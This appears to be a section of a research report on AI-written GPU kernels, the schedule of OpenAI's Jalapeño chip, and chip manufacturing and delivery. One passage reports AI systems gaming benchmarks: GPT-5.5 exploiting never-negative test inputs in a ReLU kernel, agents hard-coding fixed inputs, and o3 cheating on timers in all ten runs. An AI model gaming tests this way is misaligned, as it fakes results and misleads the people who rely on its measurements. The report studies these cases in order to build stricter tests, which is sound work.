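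**Weak baselines.** The slower the original kernel, the larger the speedup. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists speedups of more than 20,000 times over a plain PyTorch reference that nobody would use in production. A baseline can also be weak in a subtler way. KernelBench ran its PyTorch baseline with TF32 switched off. This setting lets recent NVIDIA GPUs run 32-bit matrix multiplications on their fast matrix units with slightly lower precision, so an AI-written kernel could appear much faster just by switching it on.

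In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned TF32 on for the baseline and added hidden correctness tests. The average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. The model had five independent attempts and no feedback, so the result understates what a tuning loop can do. It also predates today's best models. AI has improved a good deal on these tasks since *KernelBench* (2025), where models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of them.

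**Input sizes and hardware.** A kernel may be fast only on the input sizes and hardware its developers report. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran AI-written kernels on several NVIDIA GPUs. A typical kernel's speedup was about twice as large on its best GPU as on its worst, and the largest difference was a factor of 21. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) draws 440 input sizes from records of about 20 models in real use, so a system can't do well by tuning for one convenient size.

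**Loose correctness tests.** Some tests accept wrong answers. KernelBench accepted 16-bit results if they differed from the correct ones by less than about 0.01. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Because each output row must add up to one, the average correct value is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found the same flaw in four of 60 tasks. One kernel in their own results seemed 283 times faster but had filled in only 0.3% of its output.

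Predictable test inputs cause similar problems. KernelBench's random inputs are never negative. GPT-5.5 exploited this in a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the input had the same size as the test data, the kernel returned it unchanged, for an apparent 374-fold speedup. Chun's agents also built shortcuts around the competition's fixed inputs, such as a kernel that worked only for the word at position 137 of a text. Chun allowed these shortcuts at first, to see how far the score would rise, and later banned them as cheating.

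A kernel may also pass by calling existing software. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, one model produced correct results on 84.8% of tasks but used the requested kernel language on only 43.8%. Much of the rest relied on PyTorch's own code. This would not help on a new chip, which may not have that code yet.

**Exploiting the timer.** A program usually hands work to a GPU and carries on without waiting for it to finish. If the timer measures only one queue of work, code can move the calculation to another queue and appear to finish almost at once. Code can also store an answer during a warm-up run and return it during the timed run. In a small project that BlueDot published, OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs when told to make a training program faster. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut this to three in ten.

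Researchers have responded with stricter tests. Sakana's team released a more robust version of KernelBench later in 2025. KernelBench-Verified also tests each kernel on inputs that are three times larger, a hundred times smaller or negative. Agarwal and colleagues measure errors relative to the size of the correct answer, check that the kernel has written its whole output, and check known properties of the result, such as softmax rows adding up to one. They also time each kernel again in a separate process. MaxKernel locks its tests before tuning starts, so the agents can't change them. The strictest test is to run the new kernels inside a complete model.

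### Fast kernels inside real models

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on kernels from 11 models of different kinds and compared the results with the kernels that production software already uses. The agents worked on a B200 for 6,900 hours in total. Four of them achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on individual kernels. When the researchers put these kernels into the complete models, the best agent's average speedup was 1.25x. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

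The researchers made 110 attempts to install an agent's full set of winning kernels in a complete model, and only 22 ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with the compiler or from input sizes that the tests outside the model hadn't included. Some kernels passed every test but still ruined a model's output, and in one case an image model produced only textures.

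Kernels could also fail when combined. The agents had written 71 kernels for whole layers of a model that beat the production versions, but 26 of them gave wrong results when the researchers also replaced the smaller kernels inside those layers with the same agent's versions. When the agents instead wrote the layer kernels on top of the finished smaller ones, the number that were correct and beat the production versions rose from 45 to 80.

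An agent that writes faster kernels can be less useful. Claude Code's kernels for whole layers averaged 4.74 times the production speed, compared with 3.05 for KDA, which adds planning and review steps to the same Claude model. But after the researchers removed the faulty kernels, all 11 models ran correctly with KDA's kernels and only six with Claude Code's.

On a new chip, engineers would find many of these failures during joint testing, where each extra week delays the launch by a week. An AI system that writes somewhat slower kernels, but ones that work together, could therefore bring a chip into production sooner.

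## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, checked date by date

Jalapeño is the first accelerator OpenAI has designed for itself. It runs trained language models. Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, while Celestica builds the boards and racks. OpenAI used its own models to help design the chip, get the first samples working and write kernels. OpenAI, Broadcom and outside analysts have all published dates for the project, which makes it the fullest public case for checking how much of a schedule AI can shorten.

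OpenAI (2026) announced the chip on 24 June and published the first measurements on 25 August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). *OpenAI Jalapeño*, published the same day by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis, gives a more detailed history. SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm whose staff OpenAI had invited into its laboratories. Broadcom discussed deliveries on two earnings calls. Moomoo provides a transcript of the June call, and Statementdog provides one of the September call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

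| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring a chip team and begins design work | Shan and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | An OpenAI chip design is close to tape-out | Press reports at the time |
| About February 2025 | "Initial design" begins | Implied by OpenAI's nine months and the tape-out date |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | Bring-up starts on the first samples | Implied by the three months of bring-up that Shan and colleagues report |
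| June 2026 | Samples run language models in the laboratory | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes first results; a new stepping, B0, is in the factory | OpenAI; Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | OpenAI |
| January 2027 | Planned end of a round of reliability tests | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output leaves the factory | Shan and colleagues |

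### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Its announcement doesn't give the start or end date. If the tape-out was in November 2025, the nine months began around February 2025.

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from the first hiring in mid-2024, a date they take from an earlier SemiAnalysis article about OpenAI's chip team. Both figures can be right, since a new team may spend months choosing an architecture and a manufacturing partner before it begins what its managers later call the initial design.

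Press reports from early 2025 are harder to reconcile with the nine-month timeline, because they described an OpenAI design as nearly ready for the factory at about the time the nine months began. Perhaps OpenAI dropped or reworked that design and counted the nine months from the restart. Or perhaps it was the same chip, and "initial design" refers to a later step, such as the start of detailed work with Broadcom. Either way, the team had already learned a good deal about designing this kind of chip before the nine months began.

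Whether the project looks extraordinary depends on which dates are used. In the table below, first deployment is December 2026 and bulk output is December 2027, both still planned.

| Counting from | To tape-out | To first deployment | To bulk output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring, mid-2024 | 16 months | 29 months | 41 months |
| "Initial design", about February 2025 | 9 months | 22 months | 34 months |

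Krishna and colleagues, who build AI design tools, put the usual time to bring a leading-edge chip to market at 18 to 36 months. Jalapeño takes 22 or 29 months to reach first deployment, and both figures fall within that range. The nine-month figure isn't comparable with the range because it ends at tape-out, before any chip exists.

Sources already use the nine-month figure for different intervals. The summary line at the top of OpenAI's June announcement says that the chip went "from design to production in nine months", but the text below it gives tape-out as the endpoint. Shan and colleagues report results "just 9 months into the program", meaning nine months after tape-out. Shilov (2026) complained in June that the companies had disclosed few details, in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

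### What AI did before tape-out

According to OpenAI, AI helped engineers explore different implementations of the design and shortened the cycles of designing, measuring and verifying it. OpenAI doesn't say how much shorter the cycles became, how many engineers worked on the chip or how long it would have taken them without AI. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out from the nine-month total how much time AI saved.

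The only published measurements from the design stage concern area. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's figures for two arithmetic circuits, saying AI made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the units that apply one operation to many numbers at once 8% smaller. The AI-assisted circuits also improved on the initial versions in timing and power. OpenAI didn't specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions behind these comparisons, and an initial version is a weak baseline.

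Space is scarce on Jalapeño because its compute die is about as large as the factory's machines can print in one piece. Shrinking the matrix engine by 10% lets about 11% more of it fit in the same area. OpenAI says the savings let the team fit more computing power into the chip "on schedule". This suggests that the team used the savings to make the chip faster, not to move up the tape-out date. Without AI, the design might have gone to the factory on the same day but been somewhat slower.

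OpenAI says that "earlier generations" of its models helped with the design and bring-up, while its latest ones help to program and optimise the chip. The design went to the factory in November 2025, so no newer model can have contributed to it. Today's models might save more time on Jalapeño's successor, which OpenAI was preparing for tape-out in September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026).

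### Three months of bring-up

After the tape-out, about six months passed before bring-up began, time that AI could use to write kernels on a simulator.

OpenAI's simulator, chilisim, predicts performance to within 5% of the real hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. That is accurate enough to reject a poor kernel without running it on a chip. It may be too coarse for the last stage of tuning, where most single changes to one of Chun's kernels gained less than 3%.

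By 24 June, the samples were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of OpenAI's coding models, at what OpenAI called the production target for frequency and power. That target has since changed slightly. At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers said the laboratory chips ran at 1.70 GHz and that they planned to reach up to 1.80 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

The most useful evidence about AI comes from the next step. OpenAI's engineers used Codex, the company's coding agent, with a model from its Astra line to bring three freely downloadable models to high performance within two months. These three had not been in the original production plan. They were presumably the ones in the August benchmarks: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

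DeepSeek R1 uses multi-head latent attention, a form of attention that compresses the data the model keeps about earlier text. OpenAI had no kernel for it until the team prepared to benchmark the model. Codex then wrote one without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers, according to Shan and colleagues. Some kernels for Jalapeño run to about 3,000 lines. Early in the project, people worked with the AI on each one. Later, a larger internal version of Codex did more of the work.

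OpenAI had three models running on Jalapeño in two months, while Meta needed eight months for one model on MTIA 2i. The ratio between these times shouldn't be used in a forecast, because OpenAI's models only had to run a benchmark in a laboratory and Meta's had to serve real users. The comparison still makes it believable that AI saved weeks or months of kernel work, since the kernels didn't exist beforehand and OpenAI's specialists didn't write them.

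OpenAI also compared AI-written code with code by its own experts. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS, the AI's versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. (In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialised parts.) OpenAI warns that these figures don't apply to the full model. If the selected blocks took half the running time, for example, the full model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

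Tuning also moved quickly, and at some settings throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks. In eight days, the team went from splitting a large model across eight chips, the number on one tray, to splitting it across 32. Gains of this size are normal for young software, but a team that can double throughput in two weeks has little reason to delay a launch because of slow kernels.

### What the benchmark runs measured

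OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public SemiAnalysis benchmark that measures how quickly and efficiently a system answers requests. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, the GB200 and GB300.

OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300. Multiplying the published figures by those ratings gives the throughput per chip, and the comparison then looks quite different.

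| Model | NVIDIA system | Jalapeño's advantage per watt | Jalapeño's throughput per chip, relative to NVIDIA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.90 times | 1.11 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.67 times | 0.83 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.53 times | 0.77 times |

Performance per watt is a sensible measure for OpenAI, which has more trouble finding power than money, according to Shan and colleagues. But the number of chips also matters for the production ramp, because a factory has to make and package each one. To match the peak throughput of a GB300 fleet on the two larger models, OpenAI would need 1.2 to 1.3 times as many Jalapeño chips.

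The same results include much larger ratios. On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño delivered about 54 times as much throughput per kilowatt as NVIDIA's GB200 when each user received 535 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, the GB200 was handling only one request at a time, so the ratio applies to the extreme end of its operating range.

Shan and colleagues are enthusiastic about the chip but list several limits. OpenAI supplied all the numbers. SemiAnalysis staff watched the InferenceX runs in the laboratory but did not run the full set of tests themselves. Each test request had about 8,000 input tokens and about 1,000 output tokens. Long conversations with many turns put more strain on the memory and on the software that distributes requests. SemiAnalysis has a harder benchmark for these, AgentX, but Jalapeño had no results on it yet. The models tested were also not the newest. NVIDIA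 and AMD had already published results for larger models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are harder to move to a new chip.

The tests understated what Jalapeño could do in one respect, because they didn't use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Shan and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. They also confirmed that the models scored about as well on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, when run on Jalapeño as on NVIDIA's chips. This checks the complete models, not just single kernels.

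The runs show that Jalapeño's software could serve three demanding models quickly and correctly within about three months of the samples' arrival. They didn't test how often a chip fails in a month of continuous use, or whether a thousand racks work as well as one.

### From samples to a fleet

In its August post, OpenAI said it was still qualifying the hardware for production, maturing the software, testing more models and preparing to operate the chip at scale. It planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

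All the August results came from the A0 stepping, while B0 was still in the factory. Shan and colleagues describe B0 as an optimised version that does about 25% more work per watt. It also lets engineers trace what happens inside the chip in more detail, probably because of what they learned from A0. If B0 takes as long as A0 to get from tape-out to a laboratory, the first B0 chips should arrive by about February 2027, and they will need testing too. Meanwhile, OpenAI was collecting reliability data with data-centre partners until January and trying to shorten the time from loading dock to working rack.

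Broadcom's statements can make the chip sound further along than it was. In June, the company said it had "delivered silicon" and was on track for production in late 2026. In September, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter that ended on 2 August. But Shan and colleagues wrote on 25 August that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples, so the shipments were probably samples. Treating "shipped" as the start of volume deliveries would have dated the ramp many months too early.

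Broadcom has a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño systems in 2027, and Tan said in September that this was on track. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end. These accounts are hard to reconcile if "deploy" means that the chips are running, since a chip that leaves the factory in December won't do useful work that year. Tan has allowed for a delay between shipment and deployment elsewhere. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that he said Broadcom could ship significantly more AI chips than it forecasts, but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time.

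News from early December also points to late 2027. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports that OpenAI is discussing leasing a data centre that would hold about 300 megawatts of the chips. The site is near Austin, Texas, and large shipments won't start until late 2027, according to Faisal's summary of the report, *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (2026). Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) attributes the date to one unnamed person, though the date agrees with what SemiAnalysis published in August. SB Energy, which owns the data centre, is still negotiating billions of dollars in loans to build it, at interest rates in the high teens.

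A Jalapeño system of 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, including its control servers. At that rate, 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips and 1.3 gigawatts about a million, far more than a few laboratory samples. The true numbers will be somewhat lower because cooling and other equipment also use power. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, or up to 80,000 chips. They regard the software as proven and expect the remaining hurdles to be mostly hardware: how many chips the partners can make, and how well they can install, monitor and repair them.

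### Rubin's software and Rubin's supply

NVIDIA's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is a possible comparison for Jalapeño. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA taped out the packaged chip in October 2025, one month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño. The two chips use the same generation of memory, and their compute dies are about the same size and are made with the same generation of manufacturing technology.

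In August 2026, Jalapeño's software looked more advanced than Rubin's. Shan and colleagues had watched Jalapeño run three large models, while the only early Rubin results they had seen came from engineering samples at CoreWeave, a cloud company. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt without speculative decoding than Rubin did with it, and the cost per token was about equal. Tan, who had an incentive to overstate Jalapeño's performance, said only that it was "comparable" to Rubin on OpenAI's own workloads. Unlike OpenAI, NVIDIA had not let SemiAnalysis test its chip and publish the results, which Shan and colleagues took as a sign that Rubin's software was immature.

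That inference is weak. NVIDIA may have had commercial reasons to hold results back. It also has to support more kinds of work, because its customers train models as well as run them and bring a wide variety of existing programs. OpenAI could concentrate on a few models.

Jalapeño's software seemed to be ahead of Rubin's, but the chip was going to arrive later after tape-out and in smaller numbers. Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in late August, about ten months after tape-out. OpenAI planned its first small deployment for about 13 months after tape-out, and bulk output for about 25 months after. If software had taken the longest for both chips, one would expect the reverse. The likelier explanation is that NVIDIA already had the suppliers, rack designs and customers for a large launch, while OpenAI was doing all this for the first time.

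Comparing OpenAI's dates with NVIDIA's can't show how much AI contributed. The companies differ in experience, suppliers, customers and the range of software they must support, and any of these could move a date by months. NVIDIA's engineers presumably use AI too, so the comparison lacks a team working without it. Jalapeño's successor will allow a better test if OpenAI publishes dates for the same milestones, because the company, the partners and much of the software will be the same. Even then, a second attempt usually goes faster regardless of AI.

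### Other reasons the project could have been fast

OpenAI has changed the emphasis of its explanation for the nine-month timeline. In June, it credited close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise and the use of AI in "parts of the design and optimization process". In August, it wrote that AI had enabled the team to reach tape-out in nine months, and did not mention the other two causes in that sentence.

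Broadcom's contribution could be large. It brought finished technology for fast links between chips, high-bandwidth memory connections and advanced packaging, all of which a start-up would have to develop or buy. The racks use Broadcom's existing Tomahawk 6 network switches, and the control servers use ordinary AMD processors. This let OpenAI's engineers concentrate on the new parts.

Tan gives an example of how much the partner matters. Google developed one version of its eighth-generation TPU with Broadcom and the other with MediaTek, and Tan says Broadcom's is shipping first even though MediaTek's started earlier. He is praising his own company, and the two chips are not identical. But if he is right, changing partners can noticeably shift when a chip ships for the same customer, and no one has shown a larger effect from AI.

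Money and talent could also explain OpenAI's speed. Shan and colleagues say the speed was no surprise because OpenAI spent heavily, made pragmatic design decisions and had an exceptionally strong team. In the same paragraph, they write that the timeline shows AI is speeding up chip design. The timeline can't establish that if money and talent already account for the speed. A rich customer can pay for priority at the factory, more emulators and more engineers, each of which saves time without any AI.

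OpenAI also had the advantage of starting from scratch. Its chip doesn't have to run old programs, and its only customer also writes the software. The chip only needs to run models, which is a narrower task than training them.

The chip's design may have made the AI's job easier too. OpenAI says it made Jalapeño a "clear, predictable programming target" for both people and AI. Programmers specify where data sits, when it moves and when the cores wait for one another. If this is why Codex did so well, it would save less time on a chip with a less predictable design, and Jalapeño would be a poor guide to how much time AI saves on other accelerators.

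Shan and colleagues see the design differently. Each core has a cache that automatically controls what it keeps, whereas on most accelerators the program controls this. A kernel on Jalapeño therefore has to request data early enough for it to arrive on time, which they consider less predictable and harder to reason about. In their view, OpenAI accepted a chip that people would find tedious to program because Codex could do the tedious work. Both accounts can be true, since communication between cores could be simple while memory access within a core is not. The 3,000-line kernels suggest that writing them wasn't easy. An experiment with the same agent, the same amount of time and the same three models on another new chip could settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

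The claim about kernels for unplanned models has the best support of all the claims about AI in this project. The work had a clear starting point and a short, stated duration, and AI did at least part of it without help from OpenAI's experts. The claim about the nine-month design has the weakest support, because every rival explanation applies to it and OpenAI doesn't estimate how long the design would have taken without AI.

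### How much a faster bring-up could still save

Jalapeño's schedule runs about 25 months, from tape-out in November 2025 to bulk output in December 2027. We can use these dates to estimate how much time AI could save on a similar project.

| Stage | Approximate dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging of the first samples | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Bring-up to the first published results | May to August 2026 | 3 months |
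| Everything from there to bulk output | August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months |

If better AI halved the three months of bring-up, it would save at most six weeks, or 6% of the 25 months. Eliminating bring-up entirely would save at most 12%. Bring-up probably isn't on the critical path all the way to bulk output, so the actual savings would be smaller. The factory would still have to make B0, the reliability tests would take just as long, and the data centre in Texas would still need loans.

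Faster bring-up could plausibly move the later dates only through B0. Engineers had A0 samples from about May, and B0 was in the factory by late August. If the team waited to send B0 to the factory until it had learned enough from A0, learning that six weeks sooner would have let it send B0 six weeks sooner. Bulk output would then have come sooner only if the factory and the packaging line could also take the work early.

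AI's effect is proportionally larger if the endpoint is the first deployment. The time from the first samples in May to a first deployment in December is seven months, and six weeks is 21% of that. AI can therefore noticeably bring forward a new chip's first useful work without much changing when the chip is available in large numbers.

The same reasoning applies to the time AI has already saved. If the bring-up had taken nine months without AI, instead of three, the software would have been ready in February 2027 and the first deployment would have slipped by about two months. The software would still have been ready well before the end of 2027, when most of the chips arrive.

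Halving the nine months of design would save more. It would shorten the whole project, which runs for 34 months from February 2025, by 13%, provided the software, the factory and the data centres were also ready earlier. The time from samples to production would stay the same.

For a fleet of this size, AI may be worth more after the chips are running than before. Starting the first 100 megawatts six weeks early provides as much computing as running 12.5 megawatts for a year. If better kernels make the full 1.3 gigawatts 10% more productive, OpenAI gains the equivalent of 130 more megawatts for as long as the fleet runs.

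## Manufacturing, qualifying and installing the hardware

The kernels for a new chip are usually ready before most of the hardware. A complex chip enters production 9 to 12 months after tape-out if its first silicon needs no respin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. A platform made of several chips takes longer. Suppliers then have to build the racks, and data centres have to connect, cool and power them. Writing kernels faster doesn't directly shorten any of this work.

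### Making and packaging the chip

The factory first turns the layout into masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip. For the most advanced chips this takes two to three months, according to *ZettaLith* (2025), which proposes a design for a very large AI accelerator. Light blurs such fine patterns, so software has to adjust the shapes in advance, check how they would print and adjust them again.

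*Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2023) reports that a batch of about 25 wafers then spends 12 to 20 weeks in the factory. There is a minimum time because the factory builds each chip layer by layer and can't start one layer before it finishes the one below. Wafers also wait for machines between steps, and a customer can pay to skip some of that waiting but not the processing.

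Wong and colleagues give a much shorter time, 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon. Priority may explain the difference, since a factory can move a few sample wafers ahead of other orders, but not a full production run. The longer range is therefore better for forecasting volume production.

Ning and colleagues allow six more weeks for testing, assembly and packaging. Masks, wafers and packaging together take about six to nine months. Jalapeño's first samples took about six months.

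Six weeks may be too short for a large accelerator, because its package is much harder to assemble than an ordinary one. A package like Blackwell's joins two compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If each of the ten parts has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, 90% of packages work. If the chance falls to 97%, only 74% work, and each failure can waste nine good parts.

The parts also expand by different amounts when they heat up, which bends the package. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a 240 mm test package from Intel that was severely warped. Memory is getting harder to connect too, because HBM4, the latest generation, has twice as many pins as HBM3, and packing solder joints more tightly makes short circuits and broken connections more likely.

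Packaging and memory are also scarce. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of both the world's advanced packaging capacity and its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). A designer with finished wafers can therefore still have to wait for memory or packaging.

### Testing the hardware and preparing the data centre

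Bring-up and reliability qualification are separate from production testing, which looks for manufacturing defects in each chip. Wang points out that success in one doesn't count as success in another. A chip that runs a language model on its first day may therefore still fail qualification.

Reliability trials take a long time partly because rare faults are hard to catch. If a fault hits one server in 1,000 each month, a month-long trial with 100 servers has a 10% chance of catching it. With 1,700 servers, the number in Meta's memory test, the chance is 82%. Testing more servers can therefore shorten the trial, but only once the factory has made enough of them.

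Adding machines doesn't speed up tests for slow wear, because each machine still ages at the same rate. Microsoft ran a six-month trial of a cooling method that sends liquid through channels etched into the chip. Ahmad and colleagues report nine possible blockages, mostly early in the trial, in about 4,370 observations, and no measurable erosion. One server also completed three weeks of repeated benchmarks and a week of continuous running. Microsoft was still testing how often whole clusters would fail. Engineers can run chips hotter to age them faster, but must then show that the heat causes the same faults as normal use.

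Operators usually have to add liquid cooling and heavier power equipment before they can install an NVIDIA GB200 rack. The rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and draws about 125 kW, while most data centres provide 12 to 20 kW per rack, according to Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*. Patel and colleagues expected many smaller cloud companies to choose air-cooled versions because they would struggle to find suitable buildings.

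Companies seldom publish how long it takes to set up networking, cooling and power. The time depends mostly on whether the operator prepared the building before the racks arrived. The 20 months Meta spent on ZionEX included building a new network and data feeds, but Meta didn't report how long each took.

### How queues and capacity set the delivery date

Ning and colleagues built a model of how long a chip takes to reach the market. Leaving out design and the testing and packaging time that grows with each extra chip, the time from order to last delivery is roughly

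*T* = (*Q* + *N*)/*r* + *F* + *P*

where *Q* is the number of wafers ahead in the queue, *N* is the number the customer orders, *r* is how many the factory produces per week, *F* is the time one batch spends in the factory and *P* is the basic time for testing and packaging. Ning and colleagues use up to 20 weeks for *F* on advanced chips and 6 weeks for *P*.

The number of wafers depends on the yield, the share of chips that work. In the model, the yield is

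*Y* = (1 + *AD*/3)<sup>−3</sup>

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. For a chip of 8 square centimetres and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 49%. If about 61 such chips fit on a wafer, 30 of them work.

Suppose a customer orders 900,000 working chips. The order requires 30,000 wafers, another 20,000 wafers are ahead of it in the queue, and the factory produces 2,500 wafers a week. All times in the table are in weeks.

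| Invented case | Queue | Making the order | One batch in the factory | Testing and packaging | Last chips arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 46 |
| Customer skips the queue | 0 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 38 |
| Half as many defects | 8 | 8.6 | 20 | 6 | 42.6 |
| Factory produces 5% more per week | 7.6 | 11.4 | 20 | 6 | 45 |
| Models run 10% faster, so fewer chips needed | 8 | 10.9 | 20 | 6 | 44.9 |
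| Factory capacity halves | 16 | 24 | 20 | 6 | 66 |

Faster software changes only *N* in the formula. If AI-tuned kernels make whole models run 10% faster, the customer gets the same amount of computing from about 82,000 fewer chips and has them all about a week sooner. If the customer wants every chip it can get, the delivery date doesn't change.

The first chips arrive after 34 weeks because they ship before the rest of the order is finished. A company that counts only until the first delivery will report a schedule 12 weeks shorter than one that counts until the full fleet arrives.

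Halving the factory's output adds 20 weeks to the schedule, while doubling it saves only 10. Ning and colleagues measure a design's sensitivity to such changes with an "agility score", which is higher when the delivery date changes less.

Ning and colleagues also point out that packaging can't begin until every type of die has arrived. It also has to wait for the memory. In the starting case, the last wafers are ready in week 40. If the last memory stacks arrive in week 44, the order is complete in week 50, and skipping the queue for wafers saves no time.

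The formula is better for comparing cases than for predicting dates. Foundries rarely publish their queues, so Ning and colleagues assume there is no queue unless they are studying one, which makes their dates optimistic. They also say they can't check the model's absolute times because companies keep the necessary figures secret. The model ends with a packaged chip, so it excludes the time needed to build racks.

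### What delayed Blackwell

NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024. On an earnings call that spring, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the platform would start shipping in the second quarter, according to Quartz. Reuters reported that Blackwell missed that date, but Fortune (2024) wrote that fourth-quarter shipments would still meet an earlier plan for the second half of the year.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "ship". NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2024) reports that the company sent customers samples in its second quarter, which ended on 28 July, and would begin the production ramp in its fourth, which runs from late October to late January. A ramp that kept to this August plan could therefore have begun in 2025.

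NVIDIA changed a Blackwell mask because too few of the chips worked. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in August that the change was complete and that the chip had needed "no functional changes", according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. In October he called the problem a design flaw and said it was "100% Nvidia's fault". Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip* puts the reported delay at about three months, which fits the three-month gap between the end of NVIDIA's second quarter and the start of its fourth.

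**Packaging.** Patel and colleagues gave a more detailed explanation in early August. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use CoWoS-L, a TSMC packaging method that connects dies through small silicon bridges. They reported rumours that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges and the chip's top metal layers. This is compatible with NVIDIA's account, because a company can change the wiring and the mask without changing what the chip does. A single fault may therefore have involved both the design and the package.

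TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity and was building a new plant and converting lines that used an older method. Patel and colleagues expected the shortage to reduce the number of Blackwell chips more than it delayed the first ones. They also reported that NVIDIA would offer a simpler version with one compute die, which other companies could package. Nobody has published a separate figure for the packaging delay, and much of that delay overlapped with the redesign.

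In August, Patel and colleagues listed overheating, leaking coolant and power delivery problems in the racks, but judged most of them minor. The Next Platform also thought Huang's answer had settled the rumours of further trouble. By the end of the year, technical problems were disrupting production of the GB200 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. Liu and Gardizy reported in *Nvidia Customers Worry About Snag With New AI Chip Servers* that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to change the rack design several times.

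Foxconn and other suppliers began delivering the racks at the end of the first quarter of 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Nvidia Resolves Technical Issues with Blackwell Rack, Ramps Up Shipments*, 2025), and were increasing production rapidly by late May. The rack problems therefore seem to have delayed deliveries by about three months and rapid production growth by perhaps two more.

The Financial Times also reported software bugs and faulty connections between chips among the problems with the racks. No source attributes a separate delay to either, and none cites missing or slow kernels as a cause.

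| Cause | Approximate delay | Could faster kernel writing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Low yield from the design fault | 3 months | No |
| Shortage of packaging capacity | Unknown, partly at the same time | No |
| Overheating, leaks and faulty links in racks | 3 months to first deliveries, up to 5 to rapid growth | No |
| Software bugs in racks | Unknown, within the rack delay | Probably not, though AI might have helped to find them |

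In the summer of 2024, a flaw in the Blackwell chip held up the launch, and leaks in the racks seemed unimportant. Once NVIDIA had fixed the chip, the racks became the main cause of delay. Perfect kernels that August would not have brought the first racks to customers any sooner.

The pace of the launch probably made the delays worse. Huang said NVIDIA had to develop seven new chip designs and put them into production at the same time. Chu Wei-Chia, a SemiAnalysis analyst quoted by Fudzilla, blamed the delays on NVIDIA giving its suppliers too little time to prepare. A faster design process could make this problem more common if suppliers have to build new racks before they have learned to build the old ones.

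### Where AI can help factories and installers

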